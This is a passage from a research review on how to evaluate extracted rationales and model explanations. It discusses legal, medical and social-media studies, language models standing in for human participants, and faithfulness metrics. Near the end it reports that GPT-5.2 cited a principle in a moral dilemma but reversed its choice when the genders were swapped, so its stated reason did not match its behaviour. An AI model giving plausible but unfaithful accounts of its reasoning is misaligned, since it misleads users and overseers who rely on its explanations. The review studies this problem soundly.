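Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, tried rationale extraction on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A classifier predicts from the text of each case whether the Court found a violation. The documents average about 4,300 tokens, and the evidence is spread out. In a fair-trial case, for example, a reader needs to follow the order of events in the earlier proceedings.

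One legal expert read the facts of ten cases and marked the passages that supported the outcome. Two programs, MaRC and ISR, also selected passages. MaRC searches for a compact selection that preserves the classifier's prediction, and ISR chooses among several importance measures for each document. A second expert then saw only the selected passages, 30 sets in all, and judged whether each set supported a finding of violation and whether it was enough to infer one.

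ISR's selections failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. From one case about a flat in Moscow, ISR produced 25 fragments, including "agreement . 7 . on" and "000 . 8 . on 28". Other fragments stopped just before the legal fact that mattered. The first expert had marked whole paragraphs or long unbroken stretches, which the second expert found far more sufficient. The first expert's selections totalled 3,959 tokens across the ten cases, compared with 5,183 for MaRC, so MaRC's selections didn't fail because they contained too little text.

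The two programs did poorly here, but the result doesn't measure human accuracy, because the Court had found a violation in all ten cases and the second expert judged whether the passages supported that outcome instead of choosing between two labels. The second expert also read three versions of every case, and the first expert knew the outcome when marking passages.

The classifier also did poorly on the fragments. Its macro F1 was 0.58 on MaRC's selections and 0.60 on ISR's, compared with 0.51 on random selections and 0.77 on full documents. Unlike FRESH's predictor, it had not been trained on extracts. Requiring an extractor to select whole paragraphs would better test whether lawyers can work from extracts.

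In preparation for the study, four experts judged individual passages from five other cases and found that 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome. Namazov and colleagues dropped this measure because a single passage conveys so little about a case. Film reviews differ in this respect. People who agree on a passage may also disagree about the law. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), a study of how annotators mark up court cases, points out that two people may choose the same words for different reasons.

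There are few studies like this, partly because they take so much time. The experts in the preparatory phase spent roughly an hour on each decision. At that rate, the 3,750 answers in the 250-review study would take 3,750 hours instead of 125.

### Medicine and fact-checking

The closest medical studies gave clinicians a condensed or highlighted record, but didn't restrict them to extracted text.

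*Scalable and interpretable alternative to chart review for phenotype evaluation* describes KEEPER, a tool that condenses a patient's record into a short profile. Reviewers decided whether patients had a particular disease, such as appendicitis. They reached the same answer from the profile as from the full chart in 88.1% of cases, and reviewing 20 patients took 30 minutes instead of 67. So experts can classify from a small part of a record. But KEEPER selects structured data rather than sentences from a doctor's notes, so reviewers don't have to guess the missing part of a cut-off sentence.

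In *Development and Evaluation of a Natural Language Processing Annotation Tool*, clinicians used software that highlighted passages in patients' notes to judge whether the patients were cognitively impaired. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, averaged 0.67 between these judgements and earlier reviews of the full charts. When they disagreed, the chart reviewers had said "impaired" and the clinicians using the software had said "normal". The researchers rechecked the notes and found highlighted statements, such as a report of intact memory, that a chart reviewer could easily miss, so some of the chart reviewers' reference labels may have been wrong. However, the comparison left out patients whom the clinicians marked "undetermined", so it has the same weakness as the film-review studies that dropped undecided readers.

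Readers don't always need medical training to understand medical text. *Extracting seizure frequency from epilepsy clinic notes* asked annotators to read whole notes, rather than extracts, and judge whether a patient had had recent seizures. Clinicians were correct no more often than non-clinicians. A note may state when the last seizure was, whereas the trial reports in Evidence Inference require a reader who understands statistics and clinical outcomes.

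For fact-checking, the study by Jolly and colleagues is a closer match. Its readers judged claims from extracted sentences and matched the original label just over half the time. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) collected labels and rationales for 104 claims. But its three annotators read all five pieces of evidence for each claim before choosing a label, so their answers don't show how they would have labelled the claims from the marked words alone.

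### Tweets and photographs from disasters

*Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (Nguyen, Rudra and Nejdl, 2026) tested snippets with five classes instead of two, and with pictures as well as words. Its system sorts tweets from natural disasters into infrastructure damage, affected individuals, rescue effort, other relevant information and "not humanitarian".

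The extractor learned to select words by training on tweets in which three annotators had marked the evidence. It then matches the selected words to parts of the accompanying photograph and blurs the rest. A second model classifies the tweet from what is left. For example, the extractor kept "a bridge washed out by rains carrying debris" from a tweet about a man standing beside a damaged bridge.

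Twenty graduate students and researchers took part, in two groups of ten. Each person saw ten text snippets and ten partly blurred images, which came from different tweets. The second group saw the images that went with the first group's texts, and the texts that went with its images. Readers assigned each item to one of the five classes and said whether the task was easy or difficult, which produced 400 classifications. In a second phase, they did the same with the text and image from each tweet shown together.

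| What readers saw | Correct, set 1 | Correct, set 2 | "Difficult", set 1 | "Difficult", set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text snippet | 64% | 60% | 28% | 25% |
| Partly blurred image | 66% | 57% | 22% | 40% |
| Both | 70% | 65% | 15% | 14% |

Random guessing among five classes would be right 20% of the time, so the snippets clearly helped. With both parts, readers were also more accurate and found the task easier.

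The size of that improvement is uncertain. Accuracy, averaged over the two sets, rose from 62% with text alone to 67.5% with both. There were only 20 tweets, and each reader saw about two texts and two images per class. If tweets vary in difficulty as much as the reviews in the earlier calculation (V = 0.06), the standard error for 20 texts with ten readers each is about 6 points, which is as large as the gain. Comparing the same tweets across the two phases would reduce this uncertainty somewhat.

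The order of the phases is another problem, because by the second phase readers had already seen half of each tweet and had practised with the five classes. Some might have corrected their answers just by seeing the same text again. Showing half the readers the combined version first would have separated the effect of rereading and practice from the effect of the combined version.

It is also unclear why readers were wrong about a third of the time. The system misclassified only 18% of the test tweets, but it had learned from thousands of labelled examples how the dataset's annotators chose between classes. Those choices aren't obvious. For example, a tweet about hurricane victims whose nerves were fraying in a Houston shelter counts as "rescue effort", not "affected individuals". A reader could fully understand such a snippet and still choose the wrong class. Nobody classified the complete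 tweets in this test, so we can't tell how often that happened.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a further test with 20 images that their system and an older one had both classified correctly. The older system explains a prediction by hiding random parts of the image and measuring how the output changes. Each system kept the most important 25% of the picture. The same twenty people took part, and ten saw each system's images. They chose the right class 74% of the time with the new system and 62% with the old one. Since each group saw only one system's images, differences between the groups could explain part of the gap.

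Afterwards, all twenty saw both versions and the correct class, and picked the new system's version as more helpful 81% of the time. This question measures something different from the one that gave 74% against 62%, so the higher figure doesn't imply a bigger advantage. People can overwhelmingly prefer one version because of a small advantage if they notice it every time.

### When annotators disagree about the label

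Measuring human accuracy requires a true label for each document, but for hate speech that label is often just a majority vote. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two collections in *Disagreeing Rationales* in which annotators had labelled posts and marked the words behind their decisions. In the English collection, three people sorted each post into normal, offensive or hate speech, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the marked words. In a Portuguese collection with two expert annotators and two classes, the figures were 0.75 and 0.62.

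Suppose that two-thirds of readers would call a certain post hateful and one-third would not. The majority-vote formula gives about a 74% chance that at least two of three annotators will label it hateful. A new reader who sees the entire post will agree with the majority label 0.74 × 2/3 + 0.26 × 1/3, or 58%, of the time. A snippet that conveyed everything in the post would therefore score 58% on human accuracy, and the missing 42% would be due to disagreement among readers.

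A worse snippet could even score higher on human accuracy. Suppose two thirds of the people who read a full post call it hateful, which makes "hateful" the majority label. A snippet that preserves the reasons for doubt would split its readers two to one as well, and score 67%. If a snippet left out the context that made the other third hesitate, every reader might call the post hateful, and it would score 100%.

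The alternative is to compare the whole spread of answers. Let pₖ be the share of snippet readers who choose label k, and qₖ the share of full-text readers who do. A simple measure is

overlap = Σ min(pₖ, qₖ)

The first snippet now scores 67% and the second 100%. Muscato and colleagues tested classifiers rather than people, but found that this kind of choice can change which system looks better. One model scored higher than another against majority labels (70.4% vs. 68.7%) but lower on a version of accuracy that accounts for the spread of labels (68.8% vs. 70.2%).

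Three annotators are too few to estimate such a spread. A two-to-one vote could easily come from a population that is evenly divided, or from one where 90% agree. Homan and colleagues' advice to collect many responses per item matters little for film reviews, but it applies here. A snippet study on hate speech would first need a large group to read the full posts to establish what the snippets should convey.

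If a rationale keeps only the words that most annotators marked, it can drop a word that one annotator thought decisive. Keeping every word that anyone marked avoids this but makes the snippet longer.

### Can a language model replace the reader?

Researchers have begun to use language models in place of participants because they are fast and cheap. Several recent studies compare the two.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, compared 38 people with 38 responses each from GPT-4o and a smaller model, Mistral. The task was to identify an iris's species from its measurements, with one of two kinds of explanation or with none. People and both models rated the explanations as better than none. People were also significantly more accurate with an explanation, but GPT-4o's accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three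 conditions, so its accuracy alone would not have shown that the explanations helped people.

GPT-4o's responses also varied very little. The F statistic, which compares the differences between conditions with the variation within them, was 23 for people's ratings of how understandable the explanations were and 5,385 for GPT-4o's. Asking one model the same question 38 times mostly measures that model's consistency, so it can make a trivial difference look overwhelming.

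In the human rights study, three language models judged the same 30 sets of passages as the second expert. Without examples to learn from, the best model had a kappa of 0.40 with the expert on whether the passages were sufficient (95% interval 0.05 to 0.71), and the other two scored 0.22 and −0.03. All three were modest open models by 2026 standards, so newer ones may well do better.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 models, including some much stronger ones, on adapted versions of five published user studies. They compared only how closely each model's ranking of the explanation methods matched people's. The rank correlation averaged 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The best model, GPT-5 mini, reached 0.88.

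Three of the five studies compared only three conditions. A random ordering of three conditions has a correlation of 0.5 or more with the human order half the time, so a score of 0.5 on one of these studies is weak evidence. Results were better for a study on teaching, where eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly. Two or three would be expected to do so by chance.

Kenny and colleagues left the result most relevant to snippets out of their main analysis. On a text-classification task, the models were so accurate without explanations that adding them could improve accuracy only slightly, so Kenny and colleagues recommend extra caution with text classification.

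### Why a better model can be a worse substitute

A snippet test needs a reader who fails when an ordinary person would fail. A strong language model may not, because it can pick up cues in scattered words that people miss, as the trained machine reader did on SNLI. Suppose people are right 85% of the time with good snippets and 65% with random words, while a model is right 95% and 93% of the time. The model's scores put the two conditions in the right order, but the gap between them is 2 points instead of 20.

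Kenny and colleagues give a condition that guarantees the right order. If μ is the average human score in a condition and ε is the model's score minus the human score, the order survives whenever

|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

In this example, ε is 10 points for good snippets and 28 for random words. The difference of 18 is just below the human gap of 20. If the human gap had been only 10 points, the same errors would have reversed the order.

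Memorisation is another risk, since the reviews and their ratings may be in the model's training data. Kenny and colleagues argue that memorisation matters less when every condition uses the same inputs, because it should raise all the scores equally. Snippets differ between conditions, so that argument doesn't apply to them. A fluent snippet with an unusual phrase might be enough for the model to recall a particular review, while 40 scattered words from the same review might not. The fluent snippet would then score higher for a reason unrelated to what it conveys to people. Using reviews written after the model's training ended would avoid this.

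A model also reads differently from a paid participant. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had people and GPT-4o edit summaries for particular audiences. The data from 30 people and the simulated data led to different conclusions about which personalisation method worked. For an audience of children, GPT-4o's edited summaries averaged 157 tokens and people's averaged 88. Some participants had apparently grown tired and just deleted sentences. Fatigue makes data worse, but it also affects people who use explanations at work.

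### When simulated answers count as evidence

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a researcher would have to establish before simply replacing people with a model. The model must not have seen the test materials, or similar ones, in training, and its errors must not change the estimate of the quantity of interest. High accuracy does not guarantee the second condition. In one simulation the paper cites, model-generated labels were 90% accurate, but the resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time because the errors were related to what was being measured. In a snippet study, the model's advantage over people would have to be the same for good and random snippets, but one would expect it to differ.

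Nobody can check the second condition without human answers. Hullman and colleagues therefore prefer to combine a small human sample with a larger simulated one and correct for the difference. For a gap between two kinds of snippet, the simplest version is

corrected gap = model's gap on all reviews + (people's gap − model's gap on the reviews both have read)

Suppose the model's gap is 3 points on 5,000 reviews. People also read the snippets for 250 of those reviews, chosen at random, and on these the gap is 9 points for people and 4 for the model. The corrected estimate is 3 + (9 − 4) = 8 points. The correction removes the model's bias, whatever caused it. But the estimate is more precise than the human data alone only if the model's answers help predict people's answers on individual reviews, so a model that gets nearly everything right adds almost no precision.

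Simulated answers need less justification when they only help to decide what to test next. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to compare methods that explain a classifier through broad concepts instead of individual words. For about $7, they ran 24,560 combinations of datasets, classifiers, methods and settings, which is more than any team could recruit people to test.

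A team developing an extractor might want to compare five snippet lengths, four penalties for gaps and two ways of marking the gaps, which makes 40 versions. With 250 reviews and three readers per snippet at 50 cents an answer, a human study would cost $15,000. A model could read all 10,000 snippets for a few dollars. Screening the versions with a model can also suggest ideas to test on people. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a model predicted another model's answers better when it saw the most influential sentence than when it saw that sentence combined with key words. Rewriting the evidence into more fluent prose helped very little.

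Screening with a model is more reliable for rejecting versions than for approving them. If a strong model can't tell from a snippet whether the reviewer liked the film, people probably can't either, but people may fail even when the model succeeds. The team could discard the versions the model fails on, then test a few of the rest on people, including some that the model didn't rank first. Trying the instructions on a model before the human pilot may also reveal problems, such as two lines that conflict.

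## What can the study not tell us about the model?

Suppose a classifier calls a film review negative, and readers who see only its snippet also answer "negative". It is tempting to reason like this:

1. Readers could tell from the snippet that the review was negative.
2. So the snippet contains evidence that the reviewer disliked the film.
3. The predictor saw nothing but the snippet, and it also chose "negative".
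4. Therefore the predictor chose "negative" because of that evidence.

The first three statements can be true while the fourth is false, because the predictor may have used something else in the same snippet.

A predictor simple enough to inspect could score the invented snippet "a dull and predictable sequel" by starting from 1 and adding a weight for each word. It classifies the review as positive if the total is above zero. Most of the sequels in its training data got bad reviews, so "sequel" has a weight of −2. The other weights are small: −0.3 for "dull", −0.2 for "predictable", +0.3 for "sharp", +0.2 for "surprising" and 0 for "thriller".

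| Snippet | Total | Predictor's label | Reader's likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dull and predictable sequel | −1.5 | Negative | Negative |
| a sharp and surprising sequel | −0.5 | Negative | Positive |
| a dull and predictable thriller | +0.5 | Positive | Negative |

Suppose readers label a snippet negative because of "dull" and "predictable", while the predictor gives it the same label mainly because of "sequel". A study that uses only the original snippet would count it as a success, however many people read it. Favourable reviews of sequels would eventually reveal the difference, but only if the sample includes the predictor's mistakes, which some studies leave out.

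The study shows even less about the extractor, which may determine the label before it selects any text. If a review ends with "two stars out of five", the extractor could get the label from that rating and then select a critical phrase from elsewhere in the review. A researcher could test for this by changing "two stars" to "five stars" and checking whether the extractor then selects praise.

### Rewarding what people find convincing

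User studies can also push research in the wrong direction if teams use them to choose between methods. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user. People understand and trust a model more readily when it matches their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation that fits them can score better than an accurate one. Herman expects publication to make this worse, because researchers imitate the methods with the best scores and may never learn why users preferred them. Herman offers no experiment to support this argument, but it could plausibly apply to snippets.

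If an extractor selected only the word "sequel", readers would have to guess the label, so the extractor would score badly. But the snippet would make an attentive reader suspect that the classifier relies on that word. Adding "dull and predictable" to the snippet would raise readers' accuracy and hide the problem.

The two-module design limits this problem, since a more persuasive snippet also changes what the predictor receives. But a team can still choose the most persuasive of several extractors that predict equally well. Herman suggests building the most accurate explanation first, checking it against the model automatically, and simplifying it for people in a separate step. For example, a researcher might fit a decision tree with 40 levels and then cut it to 10. With snippets, a team could first let the extractor select as much text as it needs, then make the snippets shorter or more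 fluent and measure how much predictive accuracy falls.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a related argument about language models that predict people's choices and give reasons for them. A model might correctly predict that someone will refuse a gamble and add that the person is afraid of losing, but a program that had only seen the choice could give the same familiar reason. The model therefore deserves credit for a correct prediction and a plausible rationale, but not yet for an explanation.

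Wang argues that to earn that credit, researchers have to say what the explanation should track (here, sensitivity to losses) and find a test that a mere storyteller would fail. They could reword the gamble so the same outcome looks like a gain instead of a loss, and check whether people's choices change as the explanation implies. They should also limit the claim to the kinds of decisions they tested.

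Wang's subject is human decisions, but snippet studies have a storyteller problem too. Vo and colleagues ranked methods of explaining a classifier by how accurately students labelled film reviews from ten words. A program that never consulted the classifier and just picked the ten strongest opinion words from each review might also have done very well. The test used only reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, so words that revealed the reviewer's opinion would also match the classifier's label. Readers' accuracy therefore can't show whether a snippet explains the classifier or is just a good summary of the review. The result does support Vo and colleagues' conclusion that their own method's explanations are more comprehensible to people.

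### What the alternatives measure

Other tests fill some of these gaps, but each has its own.

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling from the snippet | Whether the text points people to a label | Which words the predictor used |
| Overlap with human highlights | Whether the extractor selects what annotators marked | Good evidence that nobody marked, and whether the model used any of it |
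| Sufficiency and comprehensiveness | How a model's output changes when text disappears | Whether people understand the text |
| Choosing the better of two models | Whether explanations expose a weak model | Whether people could predict what either model will do |
| Predicting the model on new or changed inputs | Whether people can anticipate its behaviour | Whether they know the reason for it |
| Deciding with the system's help | Whether decisions improve | What caused the improvement |

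To measure overlap, DeYoung and colleagues divide the number of words a snippet and a highlight share by the number they cover together. A result above 0.5 counts as a match. Suppose an annotator highlighted "Her scenes are funny, tense and beautifully shot" in the lighthouse review, and an extractor chose eight words starting at "are". The two share six words and together cover ten, so the overlap is 0.6. If the extractor chose "by the end I had forgiven the first hour" instead, the overlap would be zero, even though that phrase also reveals the verdict.

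DeYoung and colleagues point out that agreement with people's highlights is evidence of plausibility but doesn't establish what the model relied on. When they trained the Lei model on film reviews from labels alone, it predicted very well but scored just 0.012 out of 1 for matching highlighted passages, and 0.32 on a more lenient measure based on individual words. The predictor had received only the selected text, so the poor match isn't evidence that the selections were unfaithful.

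For methods that explain a classifier with access to the full text, DeYoung and colleagues turn sufficiency and comprehensiveness into measurements:

- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)
- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Here x is the document, r is the rationale, and m is the probability the model gives to the label it chose for the full document. If that probability is 0.95 for the full document, 0.90 for the rationale alone and 0.60 for the rest of the text, sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.35. A good rationale has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score.

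Measuring how much the model's confidence drops when words are removed can favour a different method than comparison with human highlights does. On film reviews, attention weights ranked the human-highlighted words higher than LIME did, scoring 0.42 against LIME's 0.28, where 1 is perfect. But removing the words LIME chose lowered the model's confidence more, by 0.19 compared with 0.13 for attention.

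Even human highlights can score poorly. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* tested them on six datasets, with the sufficiency scale reversed so that 1 is best. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a man who sits on a couch and the second describes him as "laying down". An annotator highlighted "sits" and "laying", which a reader would recognise as a contradiction, but the sufficiency score was 0.002. Those two words alone evidently gave little support to the model's prediction. In another case, a Wikipedia comment contained two insults and the annotator marked only one. Removing the marked insult changed the model's output by only 0.001, because the other was still there.

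The scores also depend heavily on the model. According to *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa, a neural language model and the most accurate of the four models tested, than for at least one much simpler model in most of the datasets. Some high scores mean very little. One harmless comment had no highlights at all, yet its empty rationale scored 0.971, because the model's default answer was "no attack". The paper's remedy is to rescale sufficiency so that blank text scores zero:

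(score for the rationale − score for blank text) / (1 − score for blank text)

If blank text scores 0.90 and a rationale scores 0.95, the rescaled score is 0.5.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that removing words is a reliable test for large language models. Such a model may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment word is removed, and it may change its answer when a comma is removed. Their paper is about the explanations that language models write for their own answers, but the problem affects any test that deletes parts of a language model's input.

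### The best method for one task can fail at another

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni provide the most direct evidence on whether success with snippets carries over. They compared nine explanation methods on Amazon product reviews and on abstracts of scientific papers, using two other tasks besides labelling from fragments:

- **Choosing the better model.** People saw the same text with the words that mattered most to each of two models highlighted, and had to say which model was more reasonable. One model was clearly more accurate than the other.
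- **Judging uncertain cases.** People saw a hesitant model's label, its probability, and fragments for and against that label. They then guessed the true class without seeing the full text.

Scores range from −1 to 1. Each cell lists the result for product reviews first, then abstracts. LRP is a method that traces a network's output back to the input words.

| Method | Choosing the better model | Labelling from fragments | Judging uncertain cases |
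|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| LRP, showing phrases | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |

LIME was the best of the nine methods for labelling, but its scores on the other tasks were close to zero. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that LIME finds convincing words for both sides of an uncertain case, which leaves people undecided.

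People may also have paid more attention to the model's label than to the fragments. On uncertain product reviews, LIME scored 0.50 when the model was right and −0.45 when it was wrong, and random words scored almost the same, 0.53 and −0.43. Since half of the predictions were wrong, people who mostly followed the model would average near zero whatever fragments they saw. The result therefore doesn't show that LIME's fragments were useless, but their large advantage in labelling didn't help people correct the model.

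### Can people predict what the model will do next?

Someone who understood the sequel predictor would expect it to give a negative label to a review of a sharp and surprising sequel. Labelling a snippet doesn't test for this understanding, but a test such as Hase and Bansal's does, by having people predict a model's answers to new inputs.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how accurate an explanation has to be for people to do this. They recruited 200 people through Prolific and used line charts instead of text so that participants couldn't rely on knowledge of the subject. Each chart's class depended on whether a short stretch contained a peak or a valley, and random ups and downs of similar size made this stretch hard to spot. A heat map marked the part of the chart that a simulated AI had supposedly used. Its overlap with the correct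 stretch was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group.

Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's label for 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI had used.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
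| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Reducing the overlap from 100% to 70% lowered people's accuracy by about 15 points, but reducing it further to 55% made little difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. So a small improvement in faithfulness may make no difference to users, though the result might not hold for text or for real models.

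The study also found that people can predict a model without knowing its rule. With fully correct heat maps, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 charts right. Only 12 of them named the right pattern, while nine named a wrong one and two reported none. Some may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words.

### Explanations that models write themselves

Language models can also explain their answers in prose, and several 2026 experiments tested whether these explanations help others predict the models' behavior. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how OpenAI's GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a changed version of the question. For example, one kind of change turns "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" into a question about a sports car. The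 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed question, first without seeing its explanation of the original answer and then after seeing it.

Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Each accuracy figure covers about 700 predictions, so the gain is roughly 14 more correct answers. If the two sets of predictions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 2.6 points, which is larger than the 2-point gain. People also saw each question a second time, which alone could have raised their confidence. The figures support the claim that explanations make people more confident much better than they support Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations help people anticipate the model.

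Language models in the reader's role appeared to benefit far more, with average gains of about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These gains may be inflated, because the models could apparently decline to guess. Without explanations, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time on one kind of question, below the 50% expected from guessing. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

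Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a larger experiment without human readers. They collected explanations from 18 language models on tasks such as deciding whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two details, such as the patient's age. There were 7,000 pairs of cases. The measure was the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed:

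(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the explanations have removed 30% of the errors. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. But for 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five readers made the wrong prediction.

One of these explanations came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In a moral dilemma, a car could either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle sounded reasonable, and only the swapped case showed that the model didn't base its choices on it.

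An explanation can also improve predictions by supplying information about the task rather than the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* tested this by giving a reader model one model's step-by-step reasoning and asking it to predict another's answers. Reasoning from Llama, Meta's open model, improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and of two other models' answers by 18 points on average, so about three-quarters of the benefit had little to do with Llama in particular. But some of the information is specific to the model. Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanation helped more than one from a different model that had given the same answer. Snippets have the same ambiguity, since "superb" would help a reader predict the label from almost any competent classifier.

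### From simplified tasks to real decisions

Even a person who can predict a model may not make better decisions with it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn against judging explainable AI systems by simplified tasks or users' own ratings. Baer and colleagues regard predicting the model as a minimum requirement, since explanations that can't help people do this in a controlled setting are unlikely to improve their decisions.

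The studies that Baer and colleagues review provide little reassurance. One found no relationship between automatic scores for image explanations and how well people performed with the AI's help. Another compared three kinds of heat map using ratings, simplified tasks and automatic measures, and found that the best kind depended on the method. Explanations can affect decisions, since deliberately wrong ones made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. But nobody has shown how to predict such effects from a snippet score.

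None of the seven main snippet studies tested whether people made better decisions with the classifier, but their results allow a rough estimate for one way of using snippets. If a reader sees only the snippet and has the final say, the final labels are as accurate as the reader. In the IMDB test by Treviso and Martins, people who read the words selected by the jointly trained explainer were slightly less accurate than the model, so letting them overrule it would have made the labels slightly worse.

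Snippets might be more useful for deciding which reviews to read in full. Suppose a classifier has labelled 1,000 reviews, 100 of them wrongly, and someone has time to read 200. Reading 200 at random would uncover about 20 mistakes. If odd snippets such as "sequel" led the person to 200 reviews with 30% of the labels wrong, they would find 60. An extractor that found convincing support for every label, right or wrong, would not help with this, however often readers agreed with it. A direct test would give people the labels and access to the full reviews, with or without snippets, and count the mistakes they corrected in an hour.

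### Plausibility is still worth measuring

The usual reply to these objections is that plausibility matters too, as long as researchers don't present it as faithfulness. A doctor can't act on a snippet that makes no sense, even if it is exactly what the predictor received, and automatic measures don't reliably detect such snippets. Wang likewise accepts that a plausible rationale can help communicate a possible reason or suggest a hypothesis to test.

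Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to measure plausibility more carefully. Technical terms in a medical explanation may impress a layperson even when a doctor would recognise the explanation as nonsense, so a study should record who its readers are. It should also allow for several good explanations of the same decision, particularly when people disagree about the decision. But Herrewijnen and colleagues don't think plausibility is enough, because acting on an unfaithful explanation isn't safe.

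The reply is stronger for extracted rationales than for free text, because the predictor really did receive the snippet. A team could report its result like this:

> Readers who saw only the snippet chose the true label for 85% of reviews, compared with 70% for random text of the same length. We did not test which words the predictor used.

"Readers understood the classifier's reasoning in 85% of cases" would claim far more than the team had measured.

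A team that wants to learn about the predictor's reasoning can add a simple test. After choosing a label, readers mark the word that influenced them most. The team replaces that word with a neutral one, runs the predictor again, and shows the altered snippet to new readers. If the new readers often choose a different label from the first readers but the predictor rarely changes its label, the readers and the predictor are probably relying on different words. An unchanged prediction on one snippet is weak evidence, because another word may carry the same information. In "a dull and predictable sequel", replacing "dull" would leave both the reader and the predictor at "negative". To see a difference between them, the team would have to replace both "dull" and "predictable".
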